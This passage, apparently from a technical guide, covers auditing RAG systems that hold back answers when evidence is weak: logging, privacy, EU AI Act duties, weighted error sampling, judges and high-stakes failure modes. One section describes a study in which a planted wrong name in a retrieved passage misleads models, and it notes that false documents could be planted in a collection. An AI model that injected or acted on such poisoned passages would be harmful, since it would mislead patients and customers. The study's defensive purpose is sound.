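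The log may also contain decisions that never reached anyone. In Shaw's main tests, the log contained decisions for 287 requests whose clients received no reply, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. The first three entries can't show what the customer saw, so the insurer's record needs the fourth, with proof of delivery.

### What a complete log costs

Ordinary software faults can also remove records. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found that when several processes wrote to one log at once, 9.66% of records disappeared with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. The losses stopped when each process had to lock the file and wait for the disk to save its record, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

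Beshane measured how much waiting for the disk slowed the prototype on a single computer with four parallel workers. Throughput fell from 27,193 requests per second without waiting to about 242 when the prototype waited for the disk on each record, and the median delay rose from 0.14 ms to 16 ms. Much of that delay was queueing, because only one worker could write at a time. With a single worker, the median was about 4 ms.

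An insurer that receives 10,000 questions in eight hours gets about one every three seconds. At four log entries per question, it would write only about 1.4 entries per second. Waiting for the disk is worthwhile here, since it adds only a few milliseconds to the half second the generator takes.

Larger services have to plan for the limit on how fast one chain can accept entries. In Shaw's system, writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision under light load, or 12.9 of 28.6 ms. One chain could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second while answering 99% of them within half a second, and it could accept at most about 77 entries per second. A service with 50 questions per second and two entries per question would exceed that, since it would write 100 entries per second. Separate chains increase the total capacity. Four customers with a chain each completed 273.6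 decisions per second in total, compared with 87.5 for one.

Each entry locked the chain for about 13 ms, but saving to disk took only about 2.5 ms of that. Messages between the program and the database took longer. When Shaw added 50 ms to these messages in each direction, the system delivered about one decision per second, although 30 requests arrived each second. The database should therefore be close to the program that writes to it. These figures come from one laptop, so they are a better guide to where the time goes than to how much a production server could handle.

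The operator also has to decide what happens when the system cannot write a record. Shaw's system refuses the request. In 70 runs, 65 of them with a deliberate fault, it refused 29,166 of 155,946 requests, or 18.7%. The log contained every decision that a client received. However, five runs per fault are too few to rule out rare losses, and Shaw built both the system and the program that checked it.

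Many of the refusals happened because the fault had also disabled something the system needed to make a decision, so the logging rule did not cause them. The runs in which only the log's storage filled up give the fairest measure of the rule's effect. In those runs, the system refused 16% of all requests, although it could still have decided them. About two-thirds of requests went unanswered during the 20 seconds of the fault.

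The alternative is to go ahead and save a gap marker, a note on the client's own disk that an action took place without a logged decision. Shaw tested both policies through the system's client software, with 17,810 calls and several crashes. Every action that went ahead had a logged decision or a gap marker, and 65 had both because the client had stopped waiting shortly before the decision arrived. Anyone who counts such cases has to match the records by identifier to avoid counting the same case twice. An insurer could reasonably save a gap marker and answer a question about fees, while a hospital should refuse to answer questions about drug doses unless the decision is logged.

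### Keeping the log without exposing customers

A reviewer must read the question, the passages and the answer to judge whether the evidence was sufficient. But customers put personal details in their questions. Someone who asks about cancelling a policy may mention an illness or a divorce, and a log that stores the full texts collects thousands of such messages in one place.

One answer is to log digests instead of text, as both Beshane's prototype and the one by Negi and Beshane do. A digest can prove that a text someone produces later is the original, but it is useless to a reviewer who no longer has the text. Beshane points out that it also doesn't hide information that is easy to guess. A century contains only about 36,500 dates of birth, so a computer can calculate all their digests in under a second and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this, as long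 as the people who can read the log don't have the key.

Operators can also redact the text by removing names, account numbers and similar details. Negi and Beshane tested their own redaction tool on 480 artificial screens from technical-support sessions. It removed 91.8% of the passwords and personal details that text-recognition software could read, compared with 58.1% for Microsoft's Presidio. If 500 customer messages a day each contained one such detail, a tool with that 91.8% removal rate would still leave about 41 details a day in the log.

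Redaction also removes useful text. On three types of screen that Negi and Beshane held out for the final test, their tool removed 97.4% of the sensitive details but kept only 76.3% of the words needed for the task. Customer messages are very different from support screens, so an insurer would have to measure both rates on its own data. The loss could be serious in the cancellation case, because the date the customer signed is a personal detail that also determines whether the amount is £40 or £60.

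The most practical arrangement is to keep the hash chain and the texts in separate stores. The hash chain contains identifiers, scores, thresholds and digests, and the operator keeps it for a long time. The texts are encrypted and have a fixed deletion date. Few people can open them, and every access is logged. Deleting a text does not break the chain, because the chain contains only its digest. The operator can still replay the routing rule after the deletion, but nobody can rerun the classifier on the text or judge the evidence, so any review that depends on the text has to happen before then.

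### What the EU AI Act requires

According to Shaw's summary of the EU's AI Act, Article 12 requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep these logs for at least six months. A provider is roughly the company that develops a system, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it. An insurer that builds its own assistant can be both.

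Under Article 19, as published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, the retention period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. Financial institutions that are providers must keep these logs with the documents that financial-services law already requires. Six months may be too short, because a customer with a one-year policy might not discover a wrong answer about its cancellation fee until month eleven.

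The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They now apply from the following dates:

| High-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed by use in Annex III | Recruitment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Covered by the product laws in Annex I | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The date for the first group was originally 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. Therefore, none of the three logging duties applies yet.

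The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26, according to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But it lets the European Commission limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for AI in products whose own safety laws give at least equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to set out the details. The amendment also moved machinery to a part of Annex I to which the logging duties do not directly apply.

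A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

An assistant that only answers questions about cancellation fees is probably not high-risk. In insurance, Annex III covers AI that assesses risks or sets prices for individual customers' life and health policies. A hospital's drug-dosing assistant could fall under the later date if it counts as a medical device.

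A company that builds a high-risk system on another company's language model is itself responsible for meeting the requirements. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, warn that such a company may struggle to get the technical information it needs. The audit log's field for the generator's version might then contain only a product name, which would not establish which model wrote the answer. An operator that wants to replay decisions should ask for exact version numbers, and notice of any changes, before signing the contract.

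## Reviewing the log later to measure and correct errors

Suppose the insurer's assistant receives 10,000 questions, passes 9,000 and escalates 1,000. Reviewers find that 600 of the escalated cases lacked good evidence and 400 had enough. The operator now knows there were 400 false holds, but any false passes are among the 9,000 cases that nobody reviewed. The operator might loosen the threshold to reduce false holds without knowing how many bad answers already get through.

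*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a statistics paper on AI-labelled data, describes checking only the flagged records as common practice and warns that reviewers then don't see the ones the AI missed. Pinterest faces this problem with PinSieve, a model that scores images and their text for low quality. Items with low scores pass automatically, and the rest go to reviewers. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PINSIEVE* that people label the escalated items by default but see only an audit sample of the passed ones. The log therefore records whether each label came from an escalation or an audit, and how likely the audit was to pick that item.

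### Estimating errors among the passed cases

The operator needs that probability because a useful sample rarely gives every case the same chance of review. Errors are more common among low-confidence passes, so it makes sense to review a larger share of those. In the next table, reviewers open 100 cases from each group and count a case as an error if its evidence turns out to be insufficient or conflicting.

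| Passed cases | Number | Reviewed | Errors found | Cases each review represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 8,000 | 100 | 2 | 80 | 160 |
| Low confidence | 1,000 | 100 | 15 | 10 | 150 |
| Total | 9,000 | 200 | 17 | | 310 |

The estimated error rate is 310 / 9,000, or 3.4%. Pooling the 200 reviews would give 17 / 200, or 8.5%, because half of the reviews came from a group that makes up only a ninth of the passed cases. As a formula, the weighted estimate is

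error rate = Σⱼ (Nⱼ / N) × (eⱼ / nⱼ)

where group j has Nⱼ of the N passed cases, and reviewers found eⱼ errors in the nⱼ cases they opened. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show that this works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. Confidence only sorts the cases into groups, and the random draw within each group makes the estimate valid. If reviewers had picked the 200 cases by hand, their labels alone would prove only that the error rate is somewhere between 0.2% and 98%, since the other 8,800 cases could all be good or all be bad.

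The estimate of 3.4% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 6%. More than nine-tenths of the variance comes from the high-confidence group, where each error found represents 80 cases. Reviewing more cases from larger groups can make the estimate more accurate. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, with 200 labels each. The typical error fell from 4.56 points when every confidence group got the same number of reviews to 2.46 when reviews were proportional to group size. The insurer would gain much less from a proportional split, which would reduce its standard error only from 1.3 to 1.2 points, because its small group also has the highest error rate.

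In a live system, it may be easier to pick each high-confidence case with a probability of 1 in 80 as it arrives. The system might then pick 110 cases instead of 100, and their weights would add up to 8,800. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) divides by the actual sum of the weights, which makes the estimate slightly less accurate on average but steadier. Gao and colleagues also cap extreme weights so that one rarely sampled item can't dominate the estimate.

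The same labels can be used to calculate the classifier's miss rate, the share of bad cases it passed. There were about 310 bad cases among the passes and 600 among the escalations, so the classifier missed 310 of 910, or 34%. Gao and colleagues use this rate to evaluate PinSieve. An operator should report both figures, because an error rate of 3.4% among released cases can sound negligible even when a third of the bad evidence gets through.

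A staged audit of German health insurers' websites shows how an unweighted sample can mislead. Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, used fixed rules and language models to sort 56,198 pages from 84 sites, sending 18,215 to in-depth review and giving the other 37,983 a lower priority. Another model then reread 300 of the lower-priority pages and flagged 100, including 42 as serious candidates for review. But Möller had deliberately filled this sample with pages likely to have problems. The model flagged 32 of 75 pages about benefits or legal matters and only 1 of 30 pages with few warning signs. Möller therefore warns against applying the overall one-third rate to all 37,983 pages. Even a weighted estimate would count only the model's flags, because no person checked whether the pages contained errors. The test does show that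 a lower-priority page can't be assumed to be free of problems.

### When a sample contains no errors

If reviewers open 300 random passed cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 good cases in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Under the rule of three, zero errors in n cases gives an upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate of roughly 3/n. For the insurer, 1% of 9,000 passed cases would be 90 false passes. To lower the limit to 0.1%, reviewers would need 3,000 cases with no errors.

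*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, recommends this rule and also recommends considering how thorough the search for problems was. Thoroughness matters equally when reviewing the log, because a reviewer who spends ten seconds per case can miss errors and report none.

The rule also helps plan the next sample. A formula that allocates more reviews to groups where errors vary more would allocate none to a group with no errors so far. *Who Is the Regression About?* avoids this by using 3/n as the error rate for such a group, where n is the number of reviews. If 100 reviews of a topic found no errors, its assumed error rate is 3%, so it still gets reviews.

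### How reviewers should label a case

Reviewers should judge the evidence state before the answer, because an answer can be correct even when the evidence doesn't support it. In an example from *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026), someone asks who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, the retrieved biography of Shakespeare mentions only *Hamlet*, and the model correctly answers "Shakespeare" from memory. A reviewer who started with the answer might mark the whole case correct and leave the false pass out of the statistics. Labelling both the evidence and the answer also helps locate the fault.

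| Evidence | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Right | The system worked |
| Sufficient | Wrong | The generator misread the passages, or the document is out of date |
| Insufficient or conflicting | Right | The generator remembered or guessed the answer |
| Insufficient or conflicting | Wrong | A false pass led to a wrong answer |

A third label for the answer, "declined", covers cases in which the generator gave no answer because of the gap in the evidence. The £30 cost of a false pass in the insurer's cost rule assumed that 60% of false passes lead to a wrong fee, and counting the labels replaces that guess with a measured share. Reviewers can't judge correctness from the passages alone, so they also need access to a source such as the insurer's billing records.

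Reviewers should not see the classifier's verdict when they label. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) reports an audit in which a reviewer labelled 1,000 of 19,405 records without seeing the AI's labels or reasons. The resulting correction multiplied the main automated count by 0.415.

A second reviewer should label a random subset independently. Raw agreement can look impressive only because one label is rare. Suppose two reviewers label 100 passed cases, each marks four as insufficient, and they agree on two of those four. They agree on 96 cases in total, but if each had marked four cases at random, they would still agree on about 92. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

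κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48. Commey gives the usual rule of thumb that a value above 0.6 is substantial, while one below 0.4 suggests ambiguous instructions. But kappa can also understate agreement. In a test of *ragR* (2026), a software package for evaluating RAG systems, one annotator marked all 30 statements as supported and the other marked 29, which gave a kappa of exactly 0. An operator should therefore report raw agreement, kappa and the number of cases with each label.

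Two reviewers can agree closely on this task. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026), two people labeled difficult evidence for scientific claims and agreed on 94.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.73. Two language models are a poor substitute for two people because they may have learned the same mistakes. In Möller's audit, two models agreed on 75.8% of 182 cases, with a kappa of 0.53, and Möller treats this only as a measure of consistency.

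The second reviewer should also check every error found in the high-confidence group, because one wrong label there changes the estimate by 80 cases, or almost a percentage point. The second reviewer needs to check some of the apparently good cases as well, to avoid correcting errors in only one direction.

### Acting on the labels

The most direct use of the labels is to reset the threshold. In the insurer's low-confidence group, only 85% of cases have good evidence, below the 90% its cost rule requires for an answer. The system should therefore escalate these cases too, if reviewers can handle 2,000 escalations instead of 1,000. It can keep answering cases in the high-confidence group, where 98% have good evidence. The operator should test the new threshold on a fresh sample, because it was chosen to fit the old one. Gao and colleagues set PinSieve's thresholds on one month of data and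 test them on the next.

Recording why each false pass happened also helps the operator choose the right remedy. At Pinterest, a review module assigns missed items to causes such as a badly calibrated score, an error in recognizing what the item shows, or an ambiguous policy. For the insurer, a badly calibrated score calls for recalibration or a new threshold, and a misread passage calls for a better classifier. If reviewers can't agree on whether "a fee may apply" answers the question "Is there a fee?", the operator has to clarify the definition first. Gao and colleagues do not report how common each cause was.

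Held cases can reveal gaps in the document collection. If 60 customers ask about cover for electric bicycles and the system holds back every answer, the insurer may need to write a page about it. Reviewers should first search the collection by hand, because the page may exist and the retriever may have missed it. Such misses can be common. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) examines the Danish National Encyclopedia's RAG system, which gives no answer when a search returns no documents. The standard search returned nothing for 27.8% of 1,000 real queries. A slower method, which has a language model write a hypothetical answer and then searches for similar text, returned nothing for 13.6%. At least half of the apparent gaps were therefore failures of the search, although a returned document does not necessarily contain the answer.

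Drift, a change in performance over time, is hard to see in an overall average. Suppose a new policy document raises the error rate on 500 cancellation questions from 3% to 20%. This adds 85 false passes, but the overall rate rises only from 3.4% to 4.4%, and that increase is smaller than the standard error of the insurer's sample. The operator therefore has to break the results down by topic and document source. Doing this by random sampling alone takes many hours of labeling. Commey estimates that detecting a 5-point change takes 400 to 600 cases per condition, so ten topics would need 4,000 to 6,000 labels per period, or 333 to 500 hours of work at five minutes per label.

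It takes less work to track figures that need no labels, such as the share of questions held back on each topic and the average score for each document version. A sudden change in these figures, or a newly published document, can then trigger a targeted sample for review. Some random sampling must continue everywhere, because a classifier can make high-confidence errors without any change in its scores.

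### Building test sets and retraining

Real questions from the log make better tests than invented ones. Hussain and Nielbo's results suggested that over 90% of searches needed help from a language model when the questions were also written by one. On real queries, the figure was 27.8%. Real users typed short phrases that often matched an article's wording directly, while the invented questions were longer and had more varied vocabulary.

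Commey recommends adding cases similar to each live failure to the test set, recording where every case came from, and keeping the set under version control. Past failures help catch repeated mistakes, but they don't reflect normal traffic, so the operator needs a separate random sample of traffic to estimate error rates. It is worth running the tests after every change, because in Commey's experiment, adding generic rules to a prompt cut one model's passes on a RAG test from 26 of 30 to 9.

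False passes from the log are also useful training examples because they are near misses. Qiu and colleagues trained classifiers on different kinds of insufficient evidence, then tested them on 54 hard, human-checked cases whose evidence was related to the claim but incomplete. A classifier trained on empty placeholders recognised none of these cases, compared with 21.6% for one trained on unrelated passages and 69.1% for one trained on closely related passages.

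The operator should not retrain the classifier on its own outputs. Suppose it labelled evidence "sufficient" for a question about a fee, although the evidence mentioned no fee. If nobody reviewed the case, the log would still contain that label, and training on it would reinforce the mistake. Human labels can also mislead if the model's behaviour determined which cases people labelled. Gao and colleagues tested several ways of choosing past examples for retraining and measured what share of low-quality items the new model would miss if it passed half of all items. The miss rate was 15.56% with randomly chosen examples and 71.92% with examples of the model's own errors, which is worse than passing half of the items at random.

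Their best method retrains the model on a mix of representative, uncertain and recent examples, and rejects any batch that differs too much from live traffic. In a replay of six months of past data, the average miss rate was 21.69% without retraining, 17.73% with random examples and 13.29% with this method. Only the original model has live results. It raised the share of doubtful items passed automatically from 20.48% to 41.99%, with a slightly lower estimated miss rate of 13.18%. All of these figures are for a single type of low-quality content.

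### Testing an automated judge

A language model could label all 9,000 passed cases in place of people, but its error rates would distort the result. Choi and colleagues give the correction. If the judge accepts a share s of good cases, a share α of bad cases and a share q of all cases, the true share of good cases is

θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good cases, 40% of bad ones and 93% overall. Then θ is 0.53 / 0.55, or 96.4%, and the error rate is 3.6%. If the judge really accepts 94% of good cases, the error rate is only 1.9%. People therefore have to measure s and α very precisely, which can take more labels than estimating the error rate directly. In tests on text questions, a judge reduced the number of human labels needed for only 6 of 56 pairs of models, even under ideal conditions, and it never did so on questions with images. The tests used multiple-choice questions,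 so the results may differ for evidence labels. A judge can still help find suspicious cases for people to check.

A faulty setup can also ruin an automated judge's results. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), a judge compared a RAG system with a wiki that a language model had compiled. A human check revealed that the software had cut short the source passages for 49 of 50 RAG items and none of the 50 wiki items. The judge agreed with the annotators on only 17 of the RAG items. Even after a correction, its agreement with each annotator was still below the required standard.

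The Italian IT company Protom requires such a check before a judge can influence decisions in AGO, a tool it uses to assess clients' RAG systems. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum of 100 cases for a full validation. Two people label the cases independently, and the rarer label must make up at least 30% of the set. Protom has to repeat the validation for every new field of use and every change of judge.

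Their test on 1,200 public RAG examples supports this caution. They measured how often each judge scored a supported answer above an unsupported one, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 nano did so 60.3% of the time and GPT-4o 78.3%. GPT-4.1 nano's replies were all correctly formatted and sounded plausible, so only a comparison with labels could have revealed its poor accuracy. GPT-4o's result ranged from 62% on legal contracts to 88% on expert-written questions. Newer models may do better, but an insurer should still test any judge on insurance documents. The reference labels also came from language models, although their creators had calibrated them against human labels.

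### Deciding whether to release a new version

AGO uses logged cases to decide whether a new version of a RAG system is ready for release. It gives each test case one of four outcomes: promote, manual review, block or not evaluable. A case is not evaluable when it has no measurements, for example because the checks never ran. A single blocked case blocks the release, and a single case that is not evaluable requires manual review, so missing data never counts as a pass.

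AGO also estimates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than three points below the old one's. Zeloni and colleagues used simulated cases to compare AGO's rule with a simple one that releases a version unless its observed pass rate is more than three points lower.

| True change in pass rate | Test cases | Released by simple rule | Released by AGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% |
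| 5 points worse | 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| None | 50 | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| None | 200 | 82.1% | 76.2% |
| 5 points better | 50 | 89.7% | 85.1% |
| 5 points better | 200 | 99.8% | 99.4% |

AGO releases fewer bad versions, but even with 200 cases it lets through more than one in five of them. The table uses AGO's stricter setting, and the default setting was sometimes no better than the simple rule. Because client data is confidential, Zeloni and colleagues tested the judge and the statistical rule separately and did not measure how well the complete system predicts failures in live use.

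*RAGWarrant* (Krueger, Krause and Pocquette, 2026) describes an open-source tool that requires the operator to set the acceptable loss of quality in advance. It approves a cheaper or faster version only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in quality stays within that limit. In one test on HotpotQA, a new version made about two fewer retrieval calls per question, but its quality score fell by 0.041 and the tool did not approve it. In another test, a version looked better on 12 questions, but three repeats did not reproduce the cost saving. The tool has not been tested against human judgements or in live use. The insurer could set the limit as a maximum rise in false passes, before anyone sees how much money the new version would save.

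## How far the signals can be relied on in high-stakes settings

A wrong drug dose or a missed appeal deadline can cause irreversible harm, so a hospital or legal adviser needs to know exactly what a verdict of "sufficient" means. It means only that the passages contain enough information to answer the question as asked. People can easily take it to mean also that the passages are true and current, that the generator will use them correctly, and that the answer suits the person's case.

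An answer can be wrong even when the retrieved passage is sufficient evidence for it. This could happen when a doctor asks for the maximum daily dose of a drug and the passage gives 40 mg, or when a tenant asks how long she has to appeal a court decision and the passage gives 30 days.

| Claim that fails | Dose question | Appeal question |
|---|---|---|
| The passage is true | A typing error turned 20 mg into 40 mg | The page's author misread the rule, which gives 21 days |
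| The passage is current | The regulator has since lowered the maximum to 20 mg | Parliament has since cut the period to 21 days |
| The generator uses it correctly | The answer reads "40 mg twice a day" | The answer counts from the hearing instead of the written judgment |
| The answer suits this case | The patient has kidney disease and should take at most 20 mg | The case is an eviction, where the limit is 10 days |

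These risks add up. Suppose 1% of "sufficient" verdicts are wrong, 1% of passages are false, 3% are out of date, the generator misuses 5% of passages, and 5% of answers don't fit the person. Up to 15% of the released answers could then be wrong, or about 14% if the errors are independent. A perfect classifier would lower that 15% maximum by only one percentage point.

### One passage with a plausible wrong answer

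Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested what models do when a single passage supports a wrong answer. Each question came from one of two public datasets and appeared with different sets of five passages. In the "missing" version, no passage contained the answer. In the "misleading" version, software replaced the right answer in one passage with a wrong one of the same type, and the other four passages contained no answer. For a question about who sang a song, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer" in an otherwise unchanged biography.

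The test used three open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. When told to abstain if the context lacked the information, they answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence, but 41.6% of those with a misleading passage. When they answered despite a misleading passage, they repeated the planted name 63% of the time. Chen and colleagues found far higher answer rates for missing evidence, probably in part because their cases often kept most of the needed evidence.

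| Method | Answered with a misleading passage (%) | Answered with good passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2 | 91.7 |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6 | 79.3 |
| Instruction to reason first, then decide | 37.8 | 78.5 |
| Comparison with the model's answer from memory | 13.3 | 33.4 |
| Check for passages that contradict the answer from memory | 14.0 | 54.7 |

Setiawan did not test evidence classifiers, but under the definition of sufficient context, even a perfect one would label every misleading set "sufficient", because the passages support one plausible answer. Making a classifier more accurate would therefore not help. A label for conflict would not help either, because only one of the five passages contains an answer, so nothing contradicts it. Anyone who can add documents to the collection could also plant false passages.

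Catching such an error requires information from outside the retrieved passages. The last two methods in the table use the model's memory for this. They stop most of the misleading answers but also withhold many others. If one question in 100 had a misleading passage, comparing answers would prevent about 3 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, relative to the instruction alone, and withhold about 450 other answers. Not all of those 450 would have been right, but the comparison withheld half of the answers that a model had got right from good passages.

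Memory is also useless for private facts, since no model learned a particular patient's allergies in training. A hospital would do better to compare the answer with an independent source, such as its pharmacy database. In support of this idea, the models abstained on 81.7% of the misleading questions that needed facts from several passages, compared with 52.4% of the simpler ones. Setiawan suggests that the altered name often clashed with another step of the reasoning. But agreement between sources is evidence that an answer is right only if the sources are independent, because copies of the same wrong page also agree.

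The models were small and compressed, and larger ones may be less likely to accept such passages. But a larger model would have the same difficulty if it had no other information about the fact.

### Passages that were true once

Old documents are a more ordinary source of wrong answers. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents help medical experts update clinical guidelines. In a live test, the updated recommendation scored higher for clinical acceptability than the ten-year-old original. A hospital system that had indexed only the original would have retrieved sufficient evidence for the less acceptable recommendation.

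According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), legal AI without retrieval tended to invent citations, while systems with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete. A check that a cited document exists would miss these errors. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support.

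An operator can handle much of this with ordinary code instead of a classifier. Each document needs the date it takes effect, any date on which it was replaced, and the date of its next review. The system can then remove replaced documents before the classifier runs, and hold back answers that depend on documents overdue for review. This works only if someone maintains the dates. A document with no date should count as unresolved, not as current.

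### When the generator misuses good evidence

Duke University's health system runs Scout, a platform that searches one patient's record and writes an answer with a citation for every claim. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, report that 2,635 people used it for 80,465 tasks over 11 months. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task found that the model sometimes misread doses written out in sentences and added them up incorrectly. The record contained the right information, and the totals looked plausible. Only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error.

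Duke's team changed the task so that the model copies medication details word for word and never calculates a dose. They found the fault before clinical use, and no wrong total entered a patient's chart. Other operators can use the same fix, because a program can check a copied sentence against its source but can't easily check a paraphrase or a sum.

A generator can also weaken urgent advice. Okenla, John and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-First Quantized AI*, tested a maternal-health assistant designed for Nigeria that runs on a phone without an internet connection. For a question about itching at night during pregnancy, the retrieved passage correctly advised contacting a clinic promptly, but the assistant told the woman to mention it at her next visit. The model gave better advice without the passage. An evidence classifier would have been right to approve this passage, so it would not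 have prevented the bad answer.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight RAG systems on 317 questions about the EU's data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. The systems paired two retrievers with four generators, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5. Depending on the system, between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. These rates include errors caused by bad retrieval as well as by bad use of good passages, so the generator is responsible for only some of them.

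The lowest figure, 8% for GPT-5 with a keyword retriever on the civil code, is also doubtful. The same system's rate is 16.6% on a stricter measure that counts only contradicted claims. A stricter count can't be higher than a looser one if both use the same comparison, so the two measures must differ in some other way. An operator should not take 8% as the error rate of a good legal system.

### When the answer does not fit the person

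A classifier judges the question as typed, which may leave out the most important fact. The tenant might not mention that her case is an eviction, because she doesn't know that evictions have their own deadline. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real authority supports a legal claim only for a particular jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case. Current tests of legal RAG barely cover these conditions. Only three of the 317 questions Das and colleagues used depended on jurisdiction or date.

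One possible remedy is to judge from the request alone whether it contains enough context. Scout's developers tried this with an automatic label called "context sufficiency" while studying how people used the platform. The label applied only to the text of users' prompts, not to patient charts, retrieved passages or answers, and it did not affect which answers Scout released. After physicians reviewed the results, the team dropped this label and three others because the classifications were too unreliable. This is a reason to be wary of judging from a prompt alone whether context is missing, but it is not evidence about classifiers that read the retrieved passages.

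A safer approach is for the system to require the relevant facts before it answers certain kinds of question. For a question about a dose, these might be age, weight, kidney function and current medicines. For one about an appeal, they might be the court, the type of case and the date of the written judgment. If a fact is missing, the system can ask for it. This requires only a checklist, but experts have to write one for each kind of question.

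Expert approval of a document doesn't guarantee that it fits the question. The assistant tested by Okenla and colleagues had 21,673 clinically validated passages, and fixed rules checked each retrieved passage's topic, life stage, timing and country before the model could use it. Even so, accepted passages worsened four of the 74 answers that used them. In one case, someone asked which maternal and newborn records to keep, but the system accepted a passage about nutrition and the model answered about diet. The passage was true but irrelevant, a false pass that shows an operator needs to check both accuracy and relevance.

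### When "no record found" supports a "no"

Many high-stakes questions are about absence, such as whether a patient has a recorded penicillin allergy or whether an applicant is on an exclusion list. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give a rule for these questions. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope that the evidence covers. If the evidence doesn't mention the item, "no" is justified only when the evidence is complete for S(E) and

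S(q) ⊆ S(E)

meaning that the question's scope lies entirely within the scope of the evidence. Otherwise, the right answer is "unknown".

If a patient's complete, current allergy list doesn't include penicillin, it supports the answer "no recorded penicillin allergy". Five hospital letters that don't mention penicillin aren't enough to support that answer, and neither is a complete list that ends in 2023 if the question is about today. Even with a complete, current list, the patient may have an allergy that nobody recorded.

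Min and colleagues built 2,500 pairs of cases to test this. Both cases in a pair had the same question and facts, but only one had evidence that completely covered the question. They tested three models, first without guidance and then with the rule and an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Wrong "no", without guidance (%) | Wrong "no", with rule and reasoning (%) | Wrong "unknown", without guidance (%) | Wrong "unknown", with rule and reasoning (%) |
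|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2 | 27.9 | 21.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 7.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0 | 24.8 | 0.9 | 4.9 |

The models have a serious weakness that the averages don't show. In some cases, no sentence stated whether the source was complete, so the models had to infer this from the type of source. When such a source was partial, they wrongly answered "no" in 78 to 93% of cases, even with the rule and reasoning. These cases may be the most realistic, because real documents rarely state what they leave out.

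The models did better on real drug labels, where numbered headings mark the start and end of each section, and these clear boundaries seem to help a great deal. With the rule and reasoning, all three models correctly answered "unknown" every time they saw only one subsection of the warnings. They also accepted at least 94.8% of the justified negative answers when they saw the full warnings section.

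Retrieval makes the problem worse. If a patient's allergy list spans 12 passages and the retriever returns the top five, the generator receives only part of the hospital's complete list. Questions about absence should therefore go to a full database lookup instead of a similarity search, and each source should state which people, dates and items it covers. An evidence classifier could also make the opposite error and hold back a justified "no". RINSE might do this because it partly relies on finding a phrase that could be the answer, and a complete allergy list without penicillin contains no such phrase.

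A software fault can also look like a lack of evidence. In May 2026, Scout's team found that a component could fail after it began returning evidence, which could leave the generator with none. The evidence check ran only once, earlier, so an unsupported answer could in principle have got through. The team moved the check to immediately before the final answer and added two tests that run before every release. Other operators should do the same and log "search failed" separately from "search found nothing".

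### Who gets held back

A low overall rate of false holds can hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose a hospital's assistant receives 10,000 questions, including 1,000 about rare diseases, and has few documents on those diseases. For simplicity, assume the classifier catches every case with insufficient evidence.

| | Common conditions | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 9,000 | 1,000 |
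| Cases with sufficient evidence | 8,100 (90%) | 500 (50%) |
| Share of those wrongly held back | 5% | 25% |
| False holds | 405 | 125 |
| Questions left without an answer | 1,305 (14.5%) | 625 (62.5%) |

The overall false-hold rate of 6.2% looks acceptable, but rare diseases account for almost a quarter of the false holds and only a tenth of the questions.

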